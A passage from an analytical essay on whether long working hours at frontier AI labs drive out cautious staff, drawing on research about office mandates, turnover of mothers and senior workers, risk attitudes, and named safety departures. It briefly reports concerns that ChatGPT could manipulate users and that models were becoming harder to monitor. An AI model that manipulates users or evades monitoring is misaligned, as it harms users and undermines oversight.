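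Ma explains the pattern by saying that the people who leave are "just the people who have other opportunities" (Rogelberg, 2024, *Return-to-office mandates are associated with an exodus of high performers, research finds*). Ma also suggested that women with childcare duties looked for more flexible jobs. Some leavers gave up seniority or a chance of promotion for that flexibility. Among people who changed employer, the share who moved to a job of the same or lower rank rose from 41.6% to 46.4%.

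Even when rising job demands increase turnover much more among women than among men, the share of women in a workforce falls slowly. Suppose women make up 30% of a team and 5% of each sex normally leave each quarter. If turnover rises by 20% for women and 7% for men, 6% of women and 5.35% of men will leave each quarter. After a year without hiring, the share of women falls only to 29.4%. If the higher rates became permanent and 30% of new hires were women, the share would eventually settle at about 27.6%.

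The two studies differ on whether women are more likely to leave. Van Dijcke and colleagues found no significant change in the balance of men and women among Microsoft's leavers (p = 0.44). They examined only one company for one quarter, so they may have missed a moderate difference. Microsoft's rule was also milder than a full return to the office, and a parent may be able to arrange childcare for half the week but not all of it. The evidence that senior staff leave is stronger than the evidence that women do, because it comes from both studies.

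### How far the mandates resemble long hours

Office mandates and longer working hours both take time away from life outside work, but longer hours can take much more. An employee with a one-hour commute each way who has to attend two and a half days a week loses five hours a week, while one whose expected hours rise from 50 to 70 a week loses 20. If a rule as mild as Microsoft's changed who left, a much heavier demand could have a larger effect.

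The comparison could also overstate the effect of long hours, because people may resent a return-to-office mandate for reasons unrelated to time. Kowatek mentions senior staff who were dissatisfied that managers blamed remote work for low productivity. Researchers who see their long hours as their own choice would not have that complaint. Most people who joined an AI lab recently also had some idea of the hours beforehand, whereas Microsoft's staff had become used to choosing where they worked.

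Van Dijcke and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais in which workers were willing to give up about 8% of their pay, on average, for the option of hybrid work. A minority valued it much more. A minority probably also values free evenings much more than average, so a lab could raise everyone's pay enough to satisfy the average employee and still lose the few who can't give up their evenings.

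Some employers want both office attendance and long hours, as Sergey Brin did for Google's Gemini staff. Employees with children can then no longer finish their work at home after the children go to bed. A study of departures under such a policy would be more informative about AI labs than either office study, but none seems to be public.

### Long hours and mothers' departures

In *Overwork and the Persistence of Gender Segregation in Occupations* (2013), sociologist Youngjoo Cha used an American household survey that followed full-time workers between 1996 and 2007. Cha found that in occupations where most workers were men, mothers who worked at least 50 hours a week were more likely to leave those occupations than mothers who worked fewer hours. There was no such increase among men or childless women.

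Jaffe reports in *Overworking Women* that among people who worked these hours in male-dominated fields, 6.8% of mothers left within four months, compared with 4.3% of women without children and just over 2% of men, whether or not they were fathers. If those rates held for a full year, about 19% of the mothers, 12% of the childless women and 6% of the men would leave.

Cha's study is the strongest evidence that long hours specifically push out staff with caregiving responsibilities. It found no effect among childless women, which suggests that women in general do not leave because of the hours. Mothers who worked long hours were also more likely to leave paid work entirely, but only in male-dominated occupations. Cha attributes this to more rigid expectations about hours in these occupations, designed around employees with somebody else at home to look after the family.

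The results probably point in the same direction for technical jobs at AI labs, though the size of the effect may differ. Technology companies employ mostly men, and women made up about 31% of staff at the average company in Van Dijcke and colleagues' main sample. But Cha's data are roughly 20 years old and cover many kinds of work, including law, medicine and skilled manual trades. Few of those jobs paid anything close to a frontier lab salary, which would cover a full-time nanny.

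The 50-hour threshold is also low by the labs' standards. Many people in the group above it worked 50 or 55 hours, so the study can't show how many mothers would leave at 80. The rate might be higher, because each additional hour probably adds more strain than the last, as the example of the two reviewers suggested. But it might also be lower, because the mothers still in a job at 80 hours may be the ones with the most help at home.

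Cha's measure would also exclude many departures that matter to a lab, because it covered only people who left an occupation or stopped working. A software engineer who leaves OpenAI for a startup with 50-hour weeks is still a software engineer and would not count, even though the lab would lose a reviewer. The effect of hours on resignations from a particular employer could therefore be larger than the effect Cha found, and could extend to men.

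Long hours can also affect a partner's career. *Long work hours widen the gender gap* (2008) summarizes earlier work by Cha from the American Sociological Association that compared professional women in couples where both partners worked. Mothers whose husbands worked more than 60 hours a week were 90% more likely to quit than childless women whose husbands did not work long hours. The two groups also differ in whether they have children, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of husbands' hours. Jaffe reports that men were not more likely to leave work when their wives worked long hours.

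This may help explain why fathers in Cha's later study stayed. A father at a lab can keep an 80-hour schedule if his partner cuts back or resigns from a job elsewhere. The lab's records would show no loss of parents, even if its hours had pushed his partner out of a job. Counting parents is therefore a poor way to measure how many caregivers a lab employs, because it doesn't show how much of the care each employee does.

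### Parents who leave science and technology

In more recent research on scientists and engineers in the United States, Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy found that 43% of new mothers and 23% of new fathers left full-time work in science, technology, engineering and mathematics after their first child, according to *The Cultural and Social Challenge of Promoting the Professional Value of Motherhood*. The figure for fathers suggests that the problem also affects men, even if their response is too small or too late for a four-month survey to detect.

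Some of the parents would have left without a child, and others may have left because of pay, a move or the cost of childcare, so these percentages don't measure the effect of long hours. The researchers recommended better part-time jobs and an easier route back to full-time work, which suggests that rigid schedules were part of the problem. But the study didn't measure hours, so it can't show whether parents working 45 hours a week stayed longer than those working 65.

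Academic research and AI lab work are both competitive, people in both often care deeply about their work, and there is always more to do. *Sticky steps and the gender gap* cites a study across six European countries that identified early-career caregiving as the major barrier to keeping women in science. Academics usually face it before they have a permanent job. A lab researcher of the same age may already hold a senior post and a large block of shares, so caregiving could lead to fewer departures from labs.

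*Leaving Academia* provides some evidence that family life does not explain most departures. It surveyed academics about partners who had left academic careers or given up on them. Of 955 partners, 322 had done so to prioritise the respondent's career, family responsibilities or both. The other 633 had professional reasons, such as a more appealing job elsewhere. However, respondents were describing their partners' decisions, and these categories can overlap. A researcher who calls an outside job more appealing may mean that its hours are shorter.

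### Twitter's "extremely hardcore" ultimatum

On 16 November 2022 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter less than three weeks earlier, asked its whole staff to accept longer hours or leave. He wrote that employees would need to be "extremely hardcore", which would mean "long hours at high intensity". They had until 5 p.m. New York time the next day to click a link if they wanted to stay. Anyone who did not would leave with three months' severance pay.

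Twitter's email didn't specify a number of hours, unlike Cognition's later announcement of an 80-hour week to Windsurf's staff. Twitter also treated employees who didn't reply as having resigned, whereas employees who dislike a new policy usually keep their jobs unless they choose to leave. Press estimates of the departures ranged from several hundred to about 1,200, which would be nearly a third of the remaining workforce.

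Twitter's ultimatum showed that many technology workers will refuse an open-ended demand for long hours when they have to decide within two days. It is unclear which kinds of workers refused, because Twitter never published a breakdown by seniority, age or family situation, and accounts of whole teams resigning don't show how the people who left differed from those who stayed.

Musk had dismissed about half of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees two weeks before the email. The people who received it were an unusual group because managers had chosen to keep them and many had just lost close colleagues. They could reasonably expect more dismissals, so three months' pay might have looked like the safer option even to somebody who didn't mind long hours. Musk had also ended remote work a week before the email, and some employees objected to his plans for the company.

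Other employees had strong reasons to stay that were unrelated to the work. Technology companies were cutting jobs at the time, and Van Dijcke and colleagues list 10,000 layoffs at Amazon on the same day as Musk's email. Foreign staff on H-1B visas, a common American permit for skilled workers, generally have at most 60 days after a job ends to find a new employer, change their status or leave the country. An engineer on such a visa who clicked the link may have disliked the new hours as much as a colleague who took the severance pay.

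## Whether the people who leave are the more cautious ones

Rising job demands seem to push out senior staff and mothers faster than their colleagues. Their leaving makes a lab more willing to take risks only if they are more cautious than the people who stay. Researchers have measured how risk tolerance, the willingness to accept a chance of harm for a possible gain, varies with age, parenthood and sex, mostly through household surveys and experiments with small gambles. No comparable study of frontier AI lab staff seems to exist.

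Studies usually report these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. Two people picked at random typically differ by about one standard deviation, so a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is hard to notice in everyday life.

### Age

*Risk Attitudes Across The Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2017) found that people become less willing to take risks as they grow older. It used two household surveys, one German and one Dutch, that questioned many of the same people repeatedly. The German survey asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The Dutch survey asked how strongly they agreed with six statements about money, including one about borrowing to make a profitable investment.

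The effect of age on willingness to take risks is hard to separate from the effects of birth year and survey year. Age always equals survey year minus birth year, so the three effects can't be estimated separately without a further assumption. Dohmen and colleagues replaced the survey year with that year's economic growth, assuming that people take more risks when the economy is doing well. They estimated that willingness to take risks falls by about 0.023 standard deviations per year of age, or 0.23 over a decade, which is about half the gap between men and women. The decline was steady until about age 65 and slower afterwards. A separate experiment, in which people chose between lotteries for real money, showed a similar pattern.

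These figures describe how one person changes with age. The effect of losing older staff depends on the difference between colleagues of different ages in the same year, which seems to be smaller. In the Dutch data, later generations were less willing to take risks than earlier ones had been at the same age, which cancels more than half of the ageing effect in such a comparison. By the study's coefficients, a 45-year-old would score only about 0.1 standard deviations below a 35-year-old colleague on willingness to take risks.

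It is well established that risk taking declines with age. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) combined 26 samples, totalling 187,733 people in 19 countries, and found this decline both in general and in areas such as driving, health and work. The size of the decline varied considerably between areas and samples.

However, seniority at a lab is not the same as age. A 30-year-old who has tested three generations of models may be one of a lab's most experienced reviewers. The additional leavers at Microsoft had longer tenure, but nobody showed that they were older. Experience could also make people less cautious, for instance if they have seen many launches go well despite warnings.

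### Parenthood

New parents become more cautious for a time. *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2020) uses the same German survey to compare people's answers around the birth of their first child with their own answers in other years. An earlier version, *Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (2015), included 1,243 people who had a first child while taking part in the survey.

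Women's willingness to take risks fell by 0.60 points on the 0–10 scale in the year of the birth, more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Men's fell by 0.36 points in that year and by 0.42, about a fifth of a standard deviation, when the child was one. The difference between women and men was not statistically significant. The decline began about two years before the birth, and having a second child did not add to it. The effect was no longer clearly different from zero after about five years for men and 12 for women.

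Losing new parents is worse for a lab than losing parents in general, because people with babies leave when they are most cautious. A reviewer with teenage children is probably about as cautious as they would have been without them. The study covered only the birth of children, so it provides little evidence about employees who look after a sick partner or an elderly relative.

The 2020 article also compared attitudes with behaviour. Parenthood did not change how much risk people took in the labour market. This finding is about people's own careers, not their judgement of a product, but it suggests that a lower score on a questionnaire need not change what people do at work.

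It doesn't matter for a selection effect whether parenthood makes people cautious or cautious people are more likely to have children. In the German data, parents averaged 4.46 and people without children 5.04, a gap of about 0.26 standard deviations. Part of that gap is because the parents were older. People whose first child was one to three years old averaged 4.76, only about 0.12 standard deviations below those without children. Most parents at AI labs are probably closer to this group.

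### Sex

Women tend to describe themselves as less willing to take risks than men do. In the German survey, women averaged 4.27 and men 5.14, a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Eckel and Grossman's 2008 review of experiments and Croson and Gneezy's 2009 review mostly supported the same conclusion. In one common experiment, people divide a sum of money between a safe account and a gamble that pays well on average. Charness and Gneezy reported in 2012 that men usually put 10–15% more of the sum into the gamble.

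Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, suspected that the result depended on the experimental method. They examined the most widely cited one, by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which people make ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery pays $2 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the larger prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one, while a more cautious person switches later.

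Hundreds of papers had cited this method, but only 20 reported results for men and women separately, and only three of those found a clear difference. Filippin and Crosetto obtained the original data for 54 published replications from other researchers, covering about 7,000 participants. Fewer than 10% of these studies showed a significant difference. In the pooled data, women were more cautious than men by a sixth of a standard deviation, less than a third of the gap found with the other methods.

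IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes* also notes that the gaps between men and women tend to be larger when one of the options carries no risk. A launch decision may have something like a riskless option, since the lab can wait. If the pattern carried over, men and women might differ more than usual on launch decisions, but that would be a large extrapolation from choices over a few dollars.

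### The size of an indirect shift

If age and caution are linearly related, the effect of a filter that works through age is a simple product:

fall in average caution = correlation of caution with age × fall in average age

Suppose long hours lower a team's average age by half a standard deviation, which would be four years if ages at the lab had a standard deviation of eight years. If the correlation between age and caution is 0.1 to 0.2, average caution falls by 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations. The Dutch figures suggest a correlation of about 0.14 across the whole adult population, so 0.1 to 0.2 is a reasonable range.

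The same method works for parents and women. The shift in the average is the change in a group's share of staff multiplied by the gap between that group and everyone else. The changes in share for parents and women in the table come from the earlier examples of long-run turnover.

| Change in the workforce | Assumed relation to caution | Fall in average caution, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
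| Average age falls by half a standard deviation | Correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Parents fall from 40% of staff to 25% | Parents more cautious by 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Women fall from 30% of staff to 27.6% | Women more cautious by 0.17 to 0.4 | Less than 0.01 |

The three rows add up to at most about 0.15, and that is too high because the groups overlap; many of the older staff are also parents.

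A small change in average caution can matter more at the extremes. If caution follows a bell curve and the average falls by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of staff as cautious as the original top tenth falls from 10% to about 8.4%. The chance that a team of five reviewers includes at least one such person falls from 41% to about 35%. This would be a loss if safety decisions often depend on one stubborn objector, though the workforce as a whole would change little.

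The linear assumption could be wrong, because caution might depend on a particular experience, such as having approved a model that later caused harm. Losing the four people who had that experience would then reduce caution far more than one would expect from their ages.

### Personal risks and risks to the public

These shifts are modest, and they are in general risk tolerance, which may have little to do with caution about AI. In 2002 the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a questionnaire that treats risk taking as several separate tendencies, so a person can be bold in one area of life and timid in another. As *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* describes it, people rate how likely they are to do risky things in six areas: ethics, gambling, investment, health and safety, recreation, and social life.

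More recent work partly supports the older idea that risk-taking is a general trait. Scott Highhouse and colleagues analysed a large set of answers to a revised version of the questionnaire and found a general tendency to take risks alongside the separate tendencies. But the results also depend on how researchers measure risk preference. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 358 measures with data from 579,114 people, and found notable differences between types of measure and between areas of life.

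The indirect shift would be even smaller if general caution were only weakly correlated with caution about releasing AI models. If the correlation is 0.3, and age affects caution about releases only through general caution, then a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in general caution lowers caution about releases by only 0.03 standard deviations.

Most of these measures also deal with risks to a person's own money, health or reputation. A reviewer who recommends a release exposes strangers who had no say, while much of the gain goes to the lab and its shareholders, often including the reviewer. People's caution about their own risks may therefore not predict how strictly they review a model, and someone who would never buy shares could still recommend a release too readily.

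Personal caution might even weaken a safety team. An employee who objects to a launch can lose a promotion or a job, so a reviewer with a mortgage and two children may keep quiet. A 27-year-old with savings and several job offers risks less by arguing with a vice-president. If this is common, a norm of overwork that drives out people who avoid personal risk could leave the team more willing to speak up.

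### Concern about AI among men and women

Surveys about AI itself avoid some of these problems. The most useful is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,013 experts in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. In that survey, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, while 11% of the men and 24% of the women were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

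In Pew's data, the gap in optimism between men and women was larger among people who work on AI than among the general public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. This suggests that women's lower familiarity with AI isn't the main reason for the gap, since the gap should then nearly vanish among people who work on it. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* did find that women reported more anxiety about AI than men, and less knowledge and use of it.

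Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, asking whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits (*PNAS Nexus*, January 2026). On a ten-point scale, men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87, according to NDTV. The researchers attributed the gap partly to women's greater general aversion to risk and partly to their greater exposure to harms such as job losses (Northeastern Global News, 2026).

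The gender gap in scepticism about AI disappeared when researchers told participants that AI was certain to create jobs, according to WIA Report's *Gender Differences in AI Skepticism Connected to Risk-Aversion in Women* (2026). The women's scepticism therefore seems to have been largely about uncertain economic gains. This makes the finding weak evidence that women at a lab would judge a biological weapons test more strictly than men.

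Even if Pew's gap between women and men held inside a lab, losing some women would barely change the overall level of concern. In a workforce that is 30% women, 14.9% of staff would be more concerned than excited. If the share of women fell to 27.6%, the figure would be 14.6%. Evidence on whether older or more experienced AI researchers worry more is much thinner than the evidence on sex.

Pew's results are also a limited guide to the labs. Only 12% of the experts on Pew's list completed the survey, 40% of respondents were students, and only about a fifth worked mainly for private companies. The questions about excitement and overall impact were not about catastrophic risk.

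### When worried people leave

Caution could fall much faster if people left because they were worried about AI, rather than because of their age or family situation. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that groups lose their doubters much as evaporating water loses its fastest molecules first. Those molecules take more than their share of the energy, so the remaining water cools.

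The post begins with cults that became more fervent after a prediction failed. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, expected Armageddon in 1975, and the movement survived when it didn't come. The conventional explanation is that people who have given up a great deal for a belief can't bear to admit a mistake. Yudkowsky suggests instead that the members with the most doubts leave after the failure. They had been restraining the others, so the group's average belief becomes stronger even if nobody changes their mind, and discussion among the remaining members then strengthens it further.

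At a lab, the shock might be a rushed launch or a broken promise about safety testing. If the most worried staff then resign, fewer people at the next launch meeting would ask for more time. The same thing can happen in hiring if worried people never apply. Long hours would add to the resignations by giving people who already have doubts another reason to leave.

Direct selection of this kind has a strong effect because worry about AI is very unevenly distributed. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 1,321 who answered one version of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

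In a simple example with a similar distribution, 80 of 100 researchers say 5% and 20 say 60%, so the average is 16%. If ten of the worried researchers resign, the average among the remaining 90 falls to about 11%. That drop of 0.22 standard deviations is larger than the combined total in the table. The median stays at 5%, so a lab that looked only at the median would miss the change.

Yudkowsky's post argues from analogy and doesn't test the idea, and the older theory could also explain why a cult becomes more fervent. Pew's survey offers some indirect evidence from AI. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. People who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them, but employees may also come to trust their employer, or know about precautions that outsiders can't see.

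### When worried people join and stay

Fear of AI can also attract people to a lab. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety. Someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous may conclude that others will build it anyway, and that they can best reduce the danger from inside a company with the strongest models.

Suppose all 20 worried researchers in the example of 100 accept long hours for this reason, and 20 of the other 80 leave. The average estimate among those who remain then rises from 16% to nearly 19%.

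There seems to be no direct evidence on whether worried researchers accept longer hours than others. The argument also depends on worried people acting cautiously, but worry doesn't always lead to caution. An employee who believes that a careless rival must not develop advanced AI first may want their own lab to move faster, and might support a launch that a less worried colleague would delay.

Evaporative cooling and the opposite pattern could each occur at different times. A researcher who joined to reduce the danger will probably stay as long as they think they have some influence. If managers then overrule the safety team on an important decision, the work loses most of its value to them, while the hours are as long as before. Worried staff might put up with a hard schedule for years and then leave in a group. Low attrition among a lab's safety staff in a calm year therefore doesn't guarantee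 that they would stay after a dispute.

### What current lab staff say

Many people at the labs are worried. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

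Some of the worried employees also have influence. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which relays an earlier Axios story, describes a small group of elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers and press executives for stronger safety measures. Competition for talent has raised some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers can also get considerable freedom to speak. The people with the best outside offers are therefore the most free to resign, or to stay and object.

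This is hard to reconcile with the idea that long hours have already removed nearly all cautious people from the labs, but it doesn't show that the average employee is cautious. The signatories chose to sign, and their share of employees depends on how many could have signed. If 5,000 employees had a realistic chance to sign, 1,100 signatures would be 22% of them. If 20,000 did, it would be 5.5%.

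Signature counts could also understate support for the letter, because some employees who agreed may not have signed for fear of harming their careers. Supporting an international agreement is different from being cautious about an employer's own next model, because a researcher could want every lab to slow down together and still think that theirs should not slow down alone.

The Axios report in November has a similar problem. "Many" could mean 30 people or 1,000, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who think everything is fine. Self-selection can distort a sample a great deal. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers, about three times the researchers' average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the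 difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in wording and AI progress between the two surveys.

Staff who stayed may also have become more worried because the models became more capable. This could hide the loss of cautious colleagues unless the lab had asked those colleagues about risk before they left.

Surveys that draw on a wider range of respondents include few people from the labs. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025, only nine of whom worked at frontier companies. On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. One of the five most severe risks was competition between developers, which the panel thought could lead them to release unsafe systems.

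## Why safety staff have left AI labs

Evidence from other industries can only suggest why people leave AI labs. Some former staff have publicly explained why they left, and employers or former colleagues have explained other departures. The reasons fall into four groups: health and workload, disagreement with the company, reorganisation, and money. Several of the best-known cases involve people who didn't work on safety, but they are still relevant to whether overwork pushes out experienced staff.

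### Health and workload

Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI before helping Mira Murati found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. Weng left the startup in July 2026 because "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her beyond what her health could "sustain physically", according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). She did not name a diagnosis but said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She wrote in a note to colleagues that she could no longer keep up the pace a startup requires (Business Insider, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home, 2026).

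A day after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Weng was coming back to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Her quick return is consistent with those reasons, since a researcher with one project has fewer duties than a co-founder. It also means that the frontier labs lost nobody. OpenAI regained someone who knew its earlier models, though her new job, as reported, is to make AI more capable, not to review its safety.

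Hieu Pham, a technical researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 and took a break from working at frontier labs. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026) quotes him as saying "I am burnt out". He wrote that he used to scoff at the decline in mental health but now found it "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous", and that he would seek treatment in Vietnam.

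Pham had worked at xAI before OpenAI. He said that building xAI's Grok-3 model required long hours, and that the company gave him technical tasks before his official start date. Strain can build up over several jobs, so a lab with moderate hours may lose people whom an earlier employer wore out. NDTV reported that Raj Dabre, a researcher at Google, replied to Pham's post that people at the frontier "get paid a lot" but that the pressure takes an "insane toll".

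Illness explains some other departures better than workload does. Fidji Simo, who ran the deployment of OpenAI's products, took medical leave in April 2026 for a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting. She later became a part-time adviser. Simo had the condition before joining OpenAI, so the job didn't cause it. But Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that she told staff she had postponed medical tests and new therapies to avoid missing a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far". Like carers, staff with a chronic illness have less time available for work, because treatment takes up part of their week.

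OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, stepped down at the same time to recover from cancer. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, moved to an informal advisory role after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Neither diagnosis by itself is evidence of overwork. Yang said he sometimes slept 12 hours a day and still didn't recover his energy, and someone in that state would struggle even with a 40-hour week.

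### Stress among people who work on AI safety

In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or received specialist counselling because of mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the difficulties were due partly to intense testing before the release of new models and partly to the speed at which the technology was spreading and improving (as relayed by Lee Won-ji, 2026, in South Korea's *Electronic Times*).

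The Institute's testers have to work around the labs' release dates, so competition between labs can probably overwork reviewers outside the labs too. The Institute's staff also have no shares in a lab to give them a financial reason to stay.

Stress from intense testing and stress from fear of the technology need different remedies. An employer can hire more testers or ask for more time, but shorter hours won't stop an employee from being frightened by what the models can do. Only the stress from testing supports the claim about overwork. The four sources mentioned both, and nobody has published figures on how many staff took leave or how much each cause contributed.

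The only survey figures on burnout in this field come from a 2026 survey that the researcher Spencer Greenberg discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It covered about 80 people who worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they considered high-impact. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Just over half said that psychological problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, and most of the problems were chronic strain.

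These figures can't support a precise estimate for safety staff at labs. Even in a random sample of 80 people, a result of 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This sample was not random, and people who are struggling may be more willing to answer questions about mental health. Some respondents worked on animal welfare, and there is no separate figure for lab employees. The category "cutting back or leaving" also combines people who want to work fewer hours, such as a reviewer who would like to drop from 70 to 50, with people who are preparing to resign.

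The results are not unusual either. The burnout figure is close to the 55.7% that Segal and Rachitsky found across the technology industry. In an international survey by the journal Nature, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. AI safety shares some features with academia that are unrelated to catastrophe, such as short-term posts, competition for status and an endless supply of work. However, some people in the field think burnout is common even among those who don't work especially long hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work. If so, shorter hours would help less than expected.

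### Disagreement over safety

The most prominent safety departures began at OpenAI in 2024, and those who left mainly cited disagreement. Jan Leike resigned the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In a post on X, Leike complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

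Leike's complaint was about the safety team's standing and resources, not its working hours. A team that lacks computing power may work longer to make up for it, but Leike didn't say that his had. Within the month, he moved to Anthropic, a rival lab. Such moves can make one lab much less cautious than another without changing how cautious the industry is on average.

Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week. Fortune (2024) noted that his statement seemed to suggest he did not leave over safety concerns. It also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company.

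In August 2024 Kokotajlo, who had already left OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left that year, reducing the group from about 30 people to about 16. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo did not have the company's personnel records, and who counts as part of the group is partly a matter of opinion. He described the departures as people individually giving up, not as a coordinated protest. "Giving up" could include exhaustion, but it fits losing hope in the company at least as well.

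Two more people left that autumn. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on readiness for AGI, left to do research with more independence and freedom to publish. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards. In her farewell note, she urged colleagues to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety would not be enough for much more powerful systems. She planned to take a break first, which could be a sign of tiredness or just a normal pause between jobs.

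In February 2026 two researchers resigned from different labs within days of each other. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years, citing "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising, an objection that shorter hours would not have answered. She warned that ChatGPT could manipulate users, who had told it about their medical fears and relationship problems (CNN, 2026).

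Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention. He announced it on 8 September 2026, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon did not work on a safety team. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

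Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that pressure to race and models that were becoming harder to monitor led Coxon to quit. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. So people with similar fears can make opposite decisions about whether to stay.

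The other, Samuel Marks, who leads a team on the oversight of AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, losing senior staff would reduce concern at a lab by more than the general link between age and caution suggests. But this is one manager's impression, and senior staff may seem more worried than junior colleagues because they find it easier to voice their concern.

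### Team closures and xAI's reorganisation

Some safety staff leave because their team no longer exists. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation and the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other work. Closing a team can reduce a lab's safety capacity even if nobody resigns, because its members no longer examine the same problem together.

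At xAI a larger reorganisation coincided with the loss of several safety leaders. Three had announced their departures by early 2026: Norman Mu, who led a safety team that worked on model training; Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; and Alex Chen, who worked on the models' personality and behaviour. In February co-founders Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, and Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, left within about a day of each other. At least six other researchers left within a few weeks, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-March nine of the 11 co-founders other than Elon Musk had gone, and Fortune (2026) also reported the loss of about a dozen senior engineers.

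Musk presented some of these exits as the company's decision. He wrote that a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" had meant parting with some people, and later that xAI "was not built right first time around". Former employees gave another explanation. One told The Verge that many people there were disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that this second person also said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model.

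Both accounts can be true. Musk may have dismissed some people for working too slowly while others resigned in disgust, and careful safety work can look slow to a manager who wants speed. Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* cites a former employee who also felt that the company was stuck trying to catch up with its rivals. Both former employees spoke anonymously, and neither explained why any particular co-founder left.

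xAI is a hard case for the overwork explanation. An engineer there described the team as working day and night, so the hours were probably long, and the company then lost most of its founders and several safety leaders. Someone who knew only these two facts might conclude that exhaustion had driven people out. But the former employees talked about the product, the lack of safety standards and the company's position in the race, and Musk talked about speed.

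### Money and unvested shares

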